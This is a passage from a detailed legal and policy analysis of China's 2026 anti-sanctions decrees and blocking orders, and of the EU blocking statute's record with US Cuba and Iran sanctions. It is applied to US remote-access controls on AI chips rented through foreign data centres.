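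*Industrial, supply chain rule enacted* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026), an official commentary, cites the EAR and what it calls a blockade on China's access to advanced chips among the reasons for Decree 834. Under Article 15, MOFCOM can investigate foreign companies that depart from normal market principles by interrupting transactions with Chinese partners or discriminating against them, if this causes or threatens substantial harm to the security of China's supply chains. Penalties can include barring the company from trading with China, investing there or dealing with Chinese firms, and everyone in China must carry them out. The decree does not require the government to name the foreign law beforehand, so a supplier could cut off a Chinese customer to comply with US law and then face an investigation.

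On 24 June 2026 MOFCOM set out how it will judge harm. CTILS's *China Continues to Develop its Anti-sanctions Toolkit and Put Them into Action* (2026), written by lawyers at the Chinese firm King & Wood Mallesons, says officials will consider the security of supply chains, the smooth flow of goods, capital and data through them, and China's long-term competitiveness. The lawyers suggest that halting supplies of key components at a critical stage for non-commercial reasons might count as harm. MOFCOM may inspect sites abroad unless the foreign government objects, and it may end an investigation if the foreign state or company withdraws the measure.

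Decree 835 covers more than trade. Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) requires the government to weigh whether a foreign measure violates international law, whether the foreign country has an appropriate connection to the conduct, whether the measure harms China or its companies, and anything else officials think relevant. Under Article 4, China also claims the right to regulate conduct abroad that has an "appropriate nexus" to China. If another state claims jurisdiction over the same conduct, the two governments may settle the matter by treaty or consultation. The decree gives affected companies no procedure for prompting such talks.

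The decree created the malicious entity list for foreign organisations and individuals that promote or take part in improper measures. CISTEC's *『中国反外国不当域外管轄条例』の公布・施行* (2026), a translation and analysis by a Japanese export control body, notes that the penalties are more specific than those in Article 6 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Officials can ban Chinese companies from giving data to a listed party, for example. They can also apply the penalties to organisations that the listed party controls or helped to set up or run. A listed party can apply for removal by showing that it has corrected its conduct.

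It is unclear whether the list is meant for a data centre operator that simply obeys US law. In *中国关于不当域外管辖的规定*, a note by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, 郑, 应 and colleagues (2026) distinguish foreigners who promote or take part in a measure, and so risk listing, from people inside or outside China who execute it. In CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), Deming Zhao and Sitao Zhu of the Chinese firm Global Law Office expect the list to cover mainly politicians, think tanks, scholars and advisers, and generally not businesses. White & Case, however, says the list can include foreign organisations that implement a measure. The decree does not define the difference between executing a measure and taking part in it.

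### How a prohibition takes effect

Under the Blocking Rules, a Chinese company that a foreign measure prevents from doing normal business with a third country must report this to MOFCOM within 30 days, and MOFCOM must keep the report confidential if the company asks. A company that fails to report truthfully can be warned or fined. MOFCOM then leads a group of government departments in assessing the measure. If they conclude that it is unjustified, they may decide that MOFCOM should issue a prohibition order, which they may later suspend or withdraw.

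Once an order is in force, a Chinese company that cannot follow it may apply in writing for an exemption, giving its reasons and the scope it needs. MOFCOM must decide within 30 days of accepting the application, and promptly in an emergency. The rules do not provide for automatic approval if MOFCOM misses the deadline. Only Chinese citizens and organisations may apply, so a foreign parent company cannot, but its Chinese subsidiary can.

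MOFCOM can warn a Chinese company that disobeys, order it to correct its conduct and fine it, though Morrison Foerster notes that the rules specify no amounts. A customer harmed by the disobedience can also sue for its losses, even if the defendant is not Chinese. If a foreign court enforces the blocked measure, the injured Chinese company can sue whoever benefited from the judgment. An exemption protects its holder from claims over its own compliance. The government "may" support a company that suffers significant losses by obeying China's order, but the rules do not require it to, which offers little reassurance to a company at risk of losing access to dollars.

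Under Decree 835, the Justice Ministry works with other agencies to identify improper foreign measures and may publish its findings. Once it publishes a finding, nobody may carry out the measure or help to do so. A Chinese company with special reasons to comply with the measure can ask for consent to do so within a defined scope, but the decree sets no deadline for an answer. Officials may inspect and question a company they suspect of violations and tell it to correct its conduct. They may then order that company specifically not to carry out the measure.

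Zhao and Zhu argue in their CTILS commentary that a company faces administrative penalties only if it disobeys this individual order. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons say that ignoring the published finding could itself lead to administrative as well as civil liability. The wording of Article 17 supports Zhao and Zhu, because it penalises breaking an individual order or evading countermeasures. Even if they are right, an injured Chinese customer can sue under Article 14 without waiting for an individual order.

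Official consent may not fully solve that problem either. The Blocking Rules expressly exclude exempted companies from liability, but Article 14 of Decree 835 contains no such exception. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law is a statute and ranks above a ministry's rules, so a MOFCOM exemption might not defeat a claim under Article 12 of that law either. Applicants may want to ask MOFCOM what its permission covers.

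### The order protecting five refiners

MOFCOM first used the Blocking Rules on 2 May 2026, more than five years after adopting them. Between March 2025 and April 2026, the US Treasury had sanctioned five Chinese refiners for allegedly buying Iranian oil, the largest being Hengli Petrochemical (Dalian) Refining. Fangda Partners (2026) thinks the likely reasons for MOFCOM's timing were the sanctions' effect on Hengli's many suppliers and customers and reports in April that Chinese banks might be sanctioned next.

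The order, Announcement 21, covers only the listing of the five companies, the freezing of their assets and the ban on transactions with them, not the underlying US executive orders. In a statement translated by Sinocism (2026), MOFCOM's spokesperson justified the order in the language of the Blocking Rules, arguing that Washington had improperly restricted Chinese companies' normal trade with third countries. The spokesperson added that the order did not affect China's protection of foreign-invested companies.

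Lawyers disagree about whom the order binds. Debevoise includes foreign nationals in China, while Squire Patton Boggs excludes them. On the second reading, a US company's Chinese subsidiary must obey the order, but an American executive working there need not. The Blocking Rules support this reading, since they place the duty on citizens and organisations "of China". CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* (2026), also from Global Law Office, gives the order a wider scope. The firm argues that foreign companies that disobey may face the consequences under both the Blocking Rules and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, because MOFCOM cited both.

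In practice the order does not force anyone to trade with the refiners. Fangda Partners advises that companies may still decline business for commercial, financing or insurance reasons. King & Wood Mallesons reads the order as prohibiting companies from refusing a transaction solely to comply with the US sanctions, and expects that a Chinese court would not let a company use a sanctions clause to excuse non-performance. Global Law Office accepts that parties may end contracts that the sanctions have made impossible to perform, but warns banks, insurers and shippers against refusing business they could have carried out. The outcome of a case therefore depends largely on why the company refused, and its own compliance emails may be the best evidence of that.

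Secretary of State Marco Rubio responded on 6 May, confirming that anyone complying with China's order, including foreign banks, would risk US secondary sanctions, Squire Patton Boggs reports. A bank with business in both countries could therefore face a penalty whichever country's instruction it followed. After visiting China later that month, President Trump said he was considering lifting the sanctions on the five refiners, according to media reports cited by Morrison Foerster. Lifting them would remove the contradiction without either country giving up its legal position.

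### The finding on an EU investigation

China's Justice Ministry used Decree 835 on 15 May 2026, about a month after its publication. The dispute concerned a European Commission investigation into whether foreign subsidies gave Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, an unfair advantage in the EU. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) traces the dispute to April 2024, when inspectors at Nuctech's sites in Poland and the Netherlands went beyond local servers and asked for access to work email accounts. The Commission later reportedly demanded that Chinese banks provide extensive information located in China.

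The ministry found these cross-border demands improper, describing them as "wantonly demanding extensive and unnecessary" information, as translated in Cleary Gottlieb's *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as "Unjustified"* (2026). The finding forbids any organisation or individual from carrying out the demands or helping to do so. Under the decree, it is a finding about a foreign measure, not an order to a particular company, although Global Trade Alert's database entry *China* (2026) labels it a blocking order.

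Debevoise believes the finding arguably applies outside China. It also doubts that requests to people in Europe would count as improper under the decree's own factors, since the EU has an obvious connection with them. The Nuctech case extended China's prohibitions to a conflict over disclosure. It was not about sanctions and did not require any company to refuse a customer. A US government demand for records held in China about a chip buyer's owners would resemble this case more than the refiners'.

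### Whether the rules cover rented chips

A Malaysian company that rents 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips to a customer headquartered in Shenzhen needs a US licence, because the chips total about 15.8 million TPP, above the US remote access limit of 12 million. If the company does not get a licence and turns the customer away, a US measure has prevented a Chinese company from doing normal business with a company in a third country. The 2021 Blocking Rules appear to cover that result.

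MOFCOM would face two difficulties in acting against the US rule. First, the rule places duties on chip suppliers and data centre operators, whereas the Treasury acted directly against the Chinese refiners. MOFCOM would have to treat the loss of a supplier as a restriction on the customer, which the word "restricts" probably allows. Second, it is debatable whether the US rule is unjustified. Washington relies on the American origin of the chips, and China makes the same kind of claim for Chinese goods. MOFCOM could still act, because the departments that assess a foreign measure also decide how to weigh each factor, but China's own claims weaken the argument that origin is an improper basis.

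Which Chinese rules apply also depends on which company the customer signs with. If the Shenzhen customer rents from the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company, its supplier is still a Malaysian company. If it signs with the American parent for servers in Virginia, there is no third country, and China would have to use the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law or one of the decrees. Article 19 of Decree 835 leaves improper limits on third-country trade to separate rules. Zhao and Zhu take this to mean that officials should turn to the Blocking Rules first.

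A prohibition order would help the Shenzhen customer less than its wording suggests. MOFCOM cannot fine a Malaysian operator under Article 13, which applies to Chinese citizens and organisations. The customer could sue the operator in China, but a judgment would be hard to enforce against an operator with no assets or business there. The operator also depends on the US government for its next shipment of chips. An order would most affect cloud companies and chip sellers with subsidiaries in China, and Chinese groups that run data centres abroad.

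The 30-day reporting requirement does not depend on a prohibition order, so if the Blocking Rules cover the remote access rule, Chinese companies that lose access to foreign data centres should be reporting this to MOFCOM. A customer cut off as soon as the US rule came out in mid-November 2026 would have until mid-December to report. A customer whose service is still running could reasonably argue that no restriction has reached it yet.

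### China's official response

MOFCOM first responded publicly on 17 November 2026. Its spokesperson accused the United States of arbitrarily interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and companies from other countries, Global Times reported. The accusation closely matches the scope of the Blocking Rules. In Xinhua's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026), the foreign ministry's spokesperson made a similar complaint about interference with trade between China and other countries. Neither spokesperson cited a Chinese law or announced that an assessment had begun.

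MOFCOM's choice of words in November looks deliberate because it had used different language a month earlier. On 20 October it protested against a US instruction to federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that MOFCOM called this a set of "discriminatory restrictive measures", which is the term in the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. In November MOFCOM instead described harm to trade with third countries. But a spokesperson's phrasing has no legal effect, and officials could later choose any of the four instruments.

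English-language news had reported no prohibition order against the remote access rule by early December 2026. MOFCOM often protests without going further. When Washington moved to close chip "loopholes" in June, MOFCOM only urged the United States to change course (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). Early in November, the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies over dealings with Cuba. Those sanctions were much closer to the refiners' case, yet MOFCOM initially protested and reserved the right to act (Global Times, *China urges US to correct wrongful practices over sanctions on Chinese firms*, 2026).

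China has a diplomatic reason to wait. The Associated Press noted that the remote access rule came out on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time in 2026 amid a fragile trade truce. MOFCOM made its threat conditional on the United States persisting. The 90-day period for existing services runs into February 2027, so most Chinese customers need not lose their computing power immediately.

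### Identity checks without refusal or disclosure

None of the four Chinese instruments plainly forbids a data centre operator from asking every customer for its ownership records, keeping them, serving everyone below the US threshold and sending nothing to any government. Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets someone sue if the conduct has infringed their rights, but a customer that still receives the service would struggle to show a loss. The May order concerned a sanctions listing, asset freezes and banned transactions, and did not mention checks on customers.

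The closest provision is Article 13 of Decree 834, on collecting supply chain information in China. *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* (Yu, Jiang and Jia, 2026) describes it as a ban on unauthorised investigations, but the text it translates is narrower, applying to someone who violates other Chinese laws, regulations or departmental rules while investigating or collecting information. A second translation, in Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* (2026), adds "relevant state provisions" to that list, which would widen the ban. Under either version, an operator in Johor that reads documents its customer has chosen to provide is much safer than one that sends investigators to China to look for hidden owners.

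If a future MOFCOM order blocked the whole remote access rule, a company's Chinese subsidiary that ran checks because the US Commerce Department expects them might be "observing" the blocked measure even if it accepted every customer. Fangda Partners already lists screening of Chinese companies among the areas where China may look more closely at how multinationals apply global policies. An operator that questions only its Chinese customers also creates evidence of discrimination, which could count against it under Decree 834 if it later cuts one of them off. Asking all customers the same questions, for ordinary purposes such as credit and fraud control, would reduce both risks.

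### Restraint and vagueness

Chinese officials present these laws as defensive. In an official Q&A that CISTEC translated, the Justice Ministry distinguishes Decree 835 from what it calls Western abuse of "long-arm jurisdiction" and argues that many countries use prohibition orders against foreign measures. Yuyuan Tantian's *特殊时刻,两部反制新规全方位保护中国海外利益*, a commentary in Chinese state media, uses the war over Iran to explain why the laws are needed, arguing that Chinese companies with ordinary contracts there could lose business through American pressure in a conflict between other countries.

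China's record offers some support for the claim that it has acted with restraint. MOFCOM waited more than five years to issue an order, and then protected five named companies. Debevoise sees the ministry's use of the older, narrower rules as continuing a measured approach. Zhao and Zhu point out that officials "may" publish a finding and "may" issue an order but need not do either, and that companies can ask for consent between the two steps. They think lawmakers designed these stages to limit damage to businesses and the economy.

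The same discretion can look like vagueness to foreign companies. White & Case notes that Decree 835 does not list improper measures and leaves them to later decisions. Squire Patton Boggs found no implementation details in the May order. Yu and colleagues warn that officials could conceivably treat moving a production line from China to Southeast Asia as interrupting normal transactions under Decree 834. Han Kun made a similar complaint about the 2021 law, writing that it left many questions unanswered and worried Chinese as well as foreign financial institutions.

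Restraint is more likely with penalties that officials control than with lawsuits, because officials can hold back an order or grant an exemption. A Chinese customer that loses its servers can sue under Article 12 even when the government does not want a confrontation with Washington. The foreign operator cannot ask for a ruling in advance on whether US chip controls count as "discriminatory restrictive measures".

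## Helms-Burton and the European blocking statute

China's Blocking Rules closely resemble a regulation that the European Union adopted in November 1996. It required companies to report how certain US laws affected them, forbade them to comply with those laws without permission, and let them sue for their losses. Canada and Mexico passed similar laws at about the same time, and all three were responding to US measures against trade with Cuba. Companies have faced these conflicting laws for thirty years, and their responses are the best available evidence of when a blocking statute works.

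### How US law reached foreign companies in Cuba

The US embargo on Cuba dates from the early 1960s. The Treasury's Cuban Assets Control Regulations ban almost all dealings with Cuba by anyone under US jurisdiction, including foreign companies that Americans own or control. From 1975 the Treasury licensed foreign subsidiaries to trade with Cuba, but Congress ended most of that licensing in the Cuban Democracy Act of 1992. After that, a Canadian subsidiary of an American grain trader would break US law by selling Canadian wheat to Cuba.

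This ban on trade by subsidiaries caused sharper conflicts than the more famous Helms-Burton Act that followed it. It gave an American parent company a strong reason to order its subsidiary to refuse Cuban business, while the subsidiary's own government could forbid the subsidiary to obey that order.

Congress passed the Cuban Liberty and Democratic Solidarity Act, known as Helms-Burton after its sponsors, soon after Cuban fighter jets shot down two unarmed American civilian planes in February 1996. The act wrote the embargo on Cuba into statute and added two measures that could apply to foreign companies even if they had no American owner. Title III lets US nationals sue anyone who "traffics" in property that Cuba confiscated from them after the 1959 revolution. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Havana Docks Corp. v. Royal Caribbean Cruises, Ltd* (2026), a company traffics if it knowingly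 and intentionally buys, sells or uses the property, or does business that benefits from it, without the claimant's permission. If a US claims commission has certified the original loss, the court triples the damages. Title IV bars people involved in trafficking from entering the United States, along with their spouses and minor children. In the summer of 1996 the State Department used it against directors of Sherritt, a Canadian company that mined nickel in Cuba.

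Both titles put pressure on foreign companies to leave Cuba without ordering them to, which makes compliance difficult for any government to forbid. A hotel group that gives up a Cuban resort can say that the business had become too risky, and it may be telling the truth.

### The laws of Canada, Mexico and the EU

In 1992, Canada issued an order on trade with Cuba under its Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act, which dates from the 1980s. The order requires Canadian companies to notify the attorney general of instructions on that trade from "persons in a position to direct or influence the corporation's policies", as Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs New Executive Order Imposing US Secondary Sanctions Targeting Cuba* describes them. It also forbids companies to follow such instructions if they stem from the US embargo. In practice, these instructions come from an American head office.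 Amendments that took effect in January 1997 let the attorney general block Helms-Burton judgments, let Canadian defendants recover in Canada what they had lost to such a judgment, and raised the maximum corporate fine to 1.5 million Canadian dollars.

Mexico's law of October 1996 forbids people and companies in Mexico from taking part in applying foreign laws that restrict trade or investment in breach of international law. It also forbids them from giving foreign authorities information under those laws, so companies can face contradictory rules about disclosing information as well as about refusing to do business.

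The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996) covers companies incorporated in the EU, EU nationals living there, and other people acting professionally on EU territory. A European subsidiary of an American group therefore has the same duties as a European-owned company.

- Article 2 requires anyone whose economic or financial interests a listed law affects, even indirectly, to inform the European Commission within 30 days. For a company, the duty falls on its directors and managers.
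- Article 4 prevents courts and authorities in the EU from recognising or enforcing foreign judgments and administrative decisions that give effect to a listed law.
- Article 5 forbids compliance with any requirement or prohibition based on a listed law, including a foreign court's request. The ban covers action through a subsidiary and "deliberate omission". The Commission may authorise a company to comply, fully or partly, if refusing would seriously damage its interests or the EU's.
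- Article 6 entitles companies to recover damages and legal costs from whoever caused the loss by applying a listed law. Courts may seize that party's assets in the EU, including its shares in European companies.

Article 5 is worded broadly enough to cover all three duties that chip sellers and data centres now face. If a listed US law required a European bank to identify Cuban customers and report them to Washington, complying could breach the regulation, just as closing their accounts could.

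According to a 1996 drafting paper from the Council of the European Union, one national delegation wanted European defendants in US lawsuits to get a quick decision on whether they could obey an American court. Several others asked whether independent European subsidiaries should pay for harm that their American parent had caused. The final text requires the Commission to take account of the deadlines an applicant faces, but does not set a deadline for the Commission.

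Article 9 lets member states set the penalties, requiring only that they be "effective, proportional and dissuasive". Germany can fine a company up to €500,000 and Spain about €600,000, which is little compared with what a large bank could lose in the United States. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU.

### No chip control in the annex

Article 5 applies only to laws listed in the regulation's annex. The annex currently lists only US measures on Cuba and Iran: the Cuban Democracy Act, Helms-Burton, the Cuban Assets Control Regulations, four statutes on Iran and the Treasury's regulations on Iran. It does not include the EAR or any control on AI chips. An Irish data centre that turns away a Chinese-headquartered customer because of the US remote access rule therefore does not breach the European statute.

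The entry closest to a chip control is a US rule against re-exporting controlled American goods to Iran. It does not apply to foreign-made products in which American goods make up less than 10% of the value. By listing this rule, the EU objected to a claim of jurisdiction based on the origin of goods, which is also the basis of the US chip rules. However, the objection covers only one destination and was made during a wider dispute over Iran.

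The Commission could add the remote access rule to the statute's list without new legislation. Article 1 lets it list any third country's law that applies extraterritorially and harms the interests of the EU and of its people and companies. The addition takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within two months, which either can extend by four months. A single Commission decision could therefore make an American chip licence a legal problem in Europe, but the Commission's recent conduct over Cuba suggests that it would not want the confrontation.

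### Pyjamas, a hotel and a bank

Three disputes between 1997 and 2007 show what happened when a blocking law applied to a company with an American owner. In early 1997 Wal-Mart's Canadian subsidiary stopped selling Cuban-made pyjamas because its parent feared a breach of US law. Canadian officials began to examine whether this broke the 1992 order. Within about two weeks the subsidiary put the pyjamas back on sale, despite its parent's position. Resuming sales gave the US Treasury grounds to investigate. Canada did not prosecute.

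In February 2006 the Sheraton María Isabel in Mexico City, owned by the American company Starwood, expelled a group of Cuban officials who were meeting American energy executives there. The US Treasury had told Starwood that lodging them violated the embargo. Mexico's foreign ministry later fined the hotel a little over 100,000 US dollars under Mexico's 1996 blocking law, and local authorities pursued it over separate building and licensing violations. Starwood could afford the fine, and the closure that local officials threatened was probably the more serious risk.

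In April 2007 the Austrian bank BAWAG, which the American investment firm Cerberus was buying, closed the accounts of about a hundred Cuban customers. After a public outcry, Austria's foreign ministry opened proceedings against the bank for breaching the European regulation. BAWAG and Cerberus then obtained a US licence for the bank to keep the customers, BAWAG restored the accounts, and Austria dropped the case.

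Wal-Mart Canada chose which law to break, and the Sheraton was penalized for making the opposite choice. The contradiction disappeared only in the BAWAG case, because the US government gave permission. Washington gave up little by doing so, since a hundred bank accounts in Vienna had no bearing on the survival of the Cuban government. By contrast, a licence for a Malaysian data centre to serve a large Chinese AI developer would allow what the chip rules exist to prevent.

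Even applying for a US licence is legally difficult for a European-owned company. The blocking statute's annex lists the Cuban regulations' licensing requirement among the demands that companies must not comply with, and under the Commission's 2018 guidance, a company needs the Commission's authorisation before applying to Washington.

### The settlement of 1997–98

The EU also challenged Helms-Burton at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1996. The United States regarded the act as a matter of national security and disputed the WTO's authority to judge it. A ruling either way could have damaged the organisation. In April 1997 the EU agreed to suspend the case, and the Clinton administration agreed to keep suspending Title III and to ask Congress for the power to waive Title IV.

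The United States and the European Union completed the bargain in London in May 1998. They agreed on principles to discourage investment in illegally expropriated property, and the United States waived the penalties that the French oil company Total faced over a gas project under a separate Iran law. Congress never passed the Title IV waiver. But Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama renewed the suspension of Title III every six months, so no American could sue under it for more than two decades.

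The European statute probably deserves some of the credit for the suspension of Title III, though it is hard to say how much. Clinton first suspended Title III before it took effect in August 1996, three months before the EU adopted the regulation. By then European ministers had already threatened countermeasures, and the WTO case was under way. The statute made the threat more credible because an American who won a Title III judgment against a European company could lose assets in Europe. It was mainly useful in negotiations between governments, where the president could easily offer to suspend the right to sue because that did not require repealing the act. The US similarly suspended the Affiliates Rule during its trade truce with China.

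### Lawsuits since 2019

In May 2019 the Trump administration let the suspension lapse. DW's *New US policy on Cuba threatens EU ties* (2019) said the decision could expose American, European and Canadian companies to billions of dollars in claims. Business Recorder listed American Airlines, Amazon, the Spanish hotel group Meliá and the French bank Société Générale among the early defendants.

Limits on US courts' jurisdiction protected several European defendants better than the blocking statute did. The Mata family, whose hotel in Cienfuegos the Cuban government had seized in 1962, sued Meliá, Booking.com, Expedia and Expedia's German subsidiary Trivago. In January 2020, DW reported, a US federal court excluded Meliá and the other non-American companies from the case. US courts can hear a claim against a foreign defendant only if it has a sufficient connection to the United States, and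 running a hotel in Cuba from Mallorca created little connection.

The visa ban did not depend on a court, and no European law could make the United States lift it. The State Department had barred a Meliá executive in late 2019. Alberto Navarro, the EU's ambassador in Havana, complained in an interview published by Progreso Weekly that the ban continued even though the company was no longer part of a lawsuit.

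Article 5 also created trouble for companies that only wanted to defend themselves. Iberostar, another Spanish hotel group, was sued under Title III in Florida in 2020. It believed that filing a defence might count as complying with Helms-Burton, so it applied to the Commission for authorisation. The case was then on hold for more than two years. The delegation had raised this problem in 1996, and the lack of a deadline had not solved it. Whether American judges should respect such a law is a separate question, which also arises with Chinese prohibitions.

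In 2026 the Supreme Court decided two Title III cases in favour of the claimants. One claimant, the American company Havana Docks, had a concession to run piers in the port of Havana until 2004, but Cuban forces seized the piers in 1960. The claims commission certified a loss of about $9 million plus interest. Four cruise lines used the piers between 2016 and 2019, and the trial court awarded nearly $110 million against each, about $440 million in total, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Permits Claims Against Cruise Lines for Using Cuban Docks* reports. An appeals court reversed this because the concession would have expired before the cruise lines used the piers. On 21 May 2026 the Supreme Court restored the claim by eight votes to one. It held that the confiscation had tainted the piers, so anyone who used them could be liable to the owner of the claim. The lower court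 must now consider the cruise lines' other defences.

The Court went further in *Exxon Mobil v. Corporación CIMEX*, a suit for over $1 billion against Cuban state companies that now own Exxon's former refinery and petrol stations. It held, by six votes to three, that Helms-Burton removes such companies' immunity from suit. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Says Helms-Burton Abrogates Foreign Sovereign Immunity* warns that Exxon may still be unable to collect, because Cuban state property largely keeps its separate immunity from seizure. The Court left open whether the ruling extends to companies owned by states other than Cuba. If it does, a European state-owned firm could be sued.

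Article 6 would be more useful to such a firm than it was to most earlier defendants, because recovering damages in Europe requires a claimant with assets there. An exiled family or a company that exists mainly to hold an old claim may have none, while Exxon has a large European business. Article 6 has so far had little practical effect, and there is no well-known case of a European company using it to recover a Title III award. European customers have had more success asking courts to keep contracts in force. In 2019 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch software company Exact to continue serving PAM International, a firm that traded with Cuba, after Exact tried to end their contract because of the embargo.

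### Iran after 2018

The EU faced a much larger test when President Trump withdrew the US from the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 and restored secondary sanctions. The following month, the European Commission responded with *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/1100*, which added the revived US laws to the blocking statute's annex from 7 August. European governments asked the US to exempt their companies, but it refused.

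Total signed a contract in 2017 to develop part of Iran's South Pars gas field. In May 2018 it announced that it would leave the project unless it received a US waiver. Total said that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, American shareholders held more than 30% of its shares, and it had over $10 billion of capital employed in the United States. It had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project. Total left, and the shipping company Maersk and the carmakers Daimler, Peugeot and Renault also withdrew from Iran or suspended their business there.

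In November 2018 SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between the world's banks, cut off several Iranian banks shortly after the United States sanctioned them. It gave the stability and integrity of the financial system as its reason, rather than US law. The blocking statute's updated annex names an American rule against providing such messaging to sanctioned Iranian institutions, so the case for an infringement was very strong. However, Belgium did not publicly penalise SWIFT.

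European governments also tried to remove the dependence on the dollar that made complying with US sanctions attractive. France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a company meant to settle trade with Iran without dollars. According to CSIS's *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*, it completed its first transaction in March 2020, handled only a few more and wound down in 2023.

The courts gave Article 5 more force than the governments had. Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg, bought telephone and internet services from Telekom Deutschland for about €2,000 a month. The United States put the bank back on its sanctions list in November 2018, and within days Telekom, whose parent group made about half its turnover in the United States, cancelled the contracts. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (case C-124/20), decided in December 2021, the EU's Court of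 Justice held that Article 5 applies even when no American authority has given the company an order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The 1 May 2026 Executive Order on Cuba*.

The Court accepted that a company may end a contract without giving reasons, although this lets a company comply with a listed law quietly. If the customer produces evidence suggesting that the company meant to comply with such a law, the company must prove that it had another motive. If it cannot, a national court may annul the termination, unless the effect on the company would be disproportionate. To decide whether it would be, the judge weighs the harm the company would face and whether it asked the Commission for authorisation.

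This gives a small customer real protection in principle, but it also rewards companies that prepare commercial reasons early.

Seeking authorisation from the Commission has been safer for a company that must comply with US sanctions and cannot hide why. Clearstream, the German securities depository, held shares for IFIC Holding, a German company that the Iranian state owned indirectly. After the United States sanctioned IFIC in November 2018, Clearstream blocked its dividends. In April 2020 the Commission authorised Clearstream to comply with the US measures for twelve months, and it later renewed the authorisation. IFIC learned of the decision during its lawsuit against Clearstream. It challenged the authorisation, arguing that the Commission should have heard it and considered its losses. The EU's General Court rejected the challenge in July 2023 (case T-8/21), holding that the Commission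 did not have to do either.

The European Commission's page *What is the blocking statute?* lists the criteria, which come from a second regulation of 2018. They include whether the applicant faces a US investigation, how closely it is connected with the United States, and whether the losses would threaten its survival. All the criteria concern the applicant and the wider public interest. If the EU ever listed a chip rule, a cloud company with American suppliers would easily meet these criteria, and its Chinese customer would have no right to be heard.

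### The return of the Cuba dispute in 2026

On 1 May 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14404, which lets the United States sanction foreigners who operate in chosen sectors of Cuba's economy and penalise foreign banks that handle significant transactions for sanctioned parties. CSIS counted 55 designations in the following months, including that of GAESA, the military conglomerate that dominates Cuban business.

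Companies left quickly. POLITICO's *European companies flee Cuba as US sanctions go into effect* (2026) reported that the shipping lines CMA CGM and Hapag-Lloyd, which carried an estimated 60% of Cuba's shipping traffic, had suspended service, citing the threat of sanctions. From 1 June, Iberostar gave up the hotels it ran with GAESA's tourism arm, according to sources in Free Malaysia Today's *Foreign companies take flight from US-sanctioned Cuba* (2026). Latinvex's *US Tightens Cuba Sanctions* (2026) reported in May that Sherritt, the miner whose directors had lost their US visas in 1996, had halted its joint venture. Meliá first dropped 15 hotels, then left Cuba in July after Washington blacklisted its remaining partner, the tourism ministry. ABC News' *Spanish hotel chain Meliá leaving Cuba over legal, financial hurdles from sanctions* (2026) quotes the company on "operational, legal,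 economic and financial difficulties", so US law was only one of its stated reasons. Cuba's blackouts and the collapse of tourism make that plausible.

It is unclear whether leaving broke European law, because the Commission has not added the new order to the annex. Squire Patton Boggs calls this an open question. A customer might argue that the order results from the older Cuba laws, since Article 5 also covers actions "based thereon or resulting therefrom". But Trump based the order on emergency powers, so a court could reasonably treat it as a separate measure. Until the Commission adds the order to the annex, a European company that obeys only the order probably has a good defence, while one that obeys the older embargo does not.

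The Commission showed little interest in escalating the conflict. In January it declined to comment on the first US measures (Bonini, 2026, *Cuba, the Commission fails to comment on Trump's embargo*), and in June it told POLITICO that it was encouraging a "constructive dialogue" between Washington and Havana. The Party of the European Left's *Demand for the effective activation of the European Union Blocking Statute* (2026) asked for an immediate response, and centre-left and left members of the European Parliament criticised the silence. In September Spain's foreign minister promised to stand by Spanish companies (Morales, 2026, *Spain Vows to Protect Its Businesses in Cuba Against U.S. Sanctions*). Two weeks later the Spanish group Vima was pulling back from Havana, though British, Italian and Belgian firms still operated in the Mariel port zone (Mendoza, 2026, *European Companies in Cuba*).

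The EU has missed other chances to strengthen the statute. The Commission consulted on a reform in 2021 but did not bring forward the proposal it had planned. In 2025 members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to list the US sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court under the statute. Some lawyers now look to a different tool. In Translating Cuba's *Concern Grows Among Spanish Companies in Cuba Over Helms-Burton*, one of them, Viñals, says the statute can do little against a US blacklisting and points to the Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023, which allows the EU to retaliate with trade measures but has never been used.

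On 5 November the Treasury extended Executive Order 14404 to Cuba's electronics, manufacturing, marine and technology sectors (OFAC, *Determination Pursuant to Section 2(a)(i)(A) of Executive Order 14404*, 2026). A European firm that built a data centre in Havana would now risk sanctions whatever chips it used. Martinez (2026) points out in *Cubans in Europe Investing in Cuba May Face U.S. Sanctions* that a business can be legal in the investor's own country and still lead to sanctions.

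### What the record suggests for chips

The European statute helped governments bargain in the 1990s and gave a few customers grounds to sue. It rarely led to fines, and it did not keep large companies in Iran or Cuba once they believed the American threat. CSIS expects that most firms will find their Cuban business too small to risk losing access to dollars. Total's figures show the same trade-off for a project in a much bigger market.

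Companies may choose differently when the blocking state is China. Many chip sellers, cloud companies and their customers have large businesses there, and Beijing can freeze assets, block data transfers and exclude a company from the market, whereas a German authority can impose a fine of half a million euros. Chinese officials also have a political reason to make an example of a company, which European officials dealing with an ally mostly lacked. Wal-Mart Canada is the better precedent, because it had stores, staff and customers in the blocking state and obeyed that state. The same pressure would not work on a data centre in Johor with no business in China, which is more like Total than Wal-Mart Canada.

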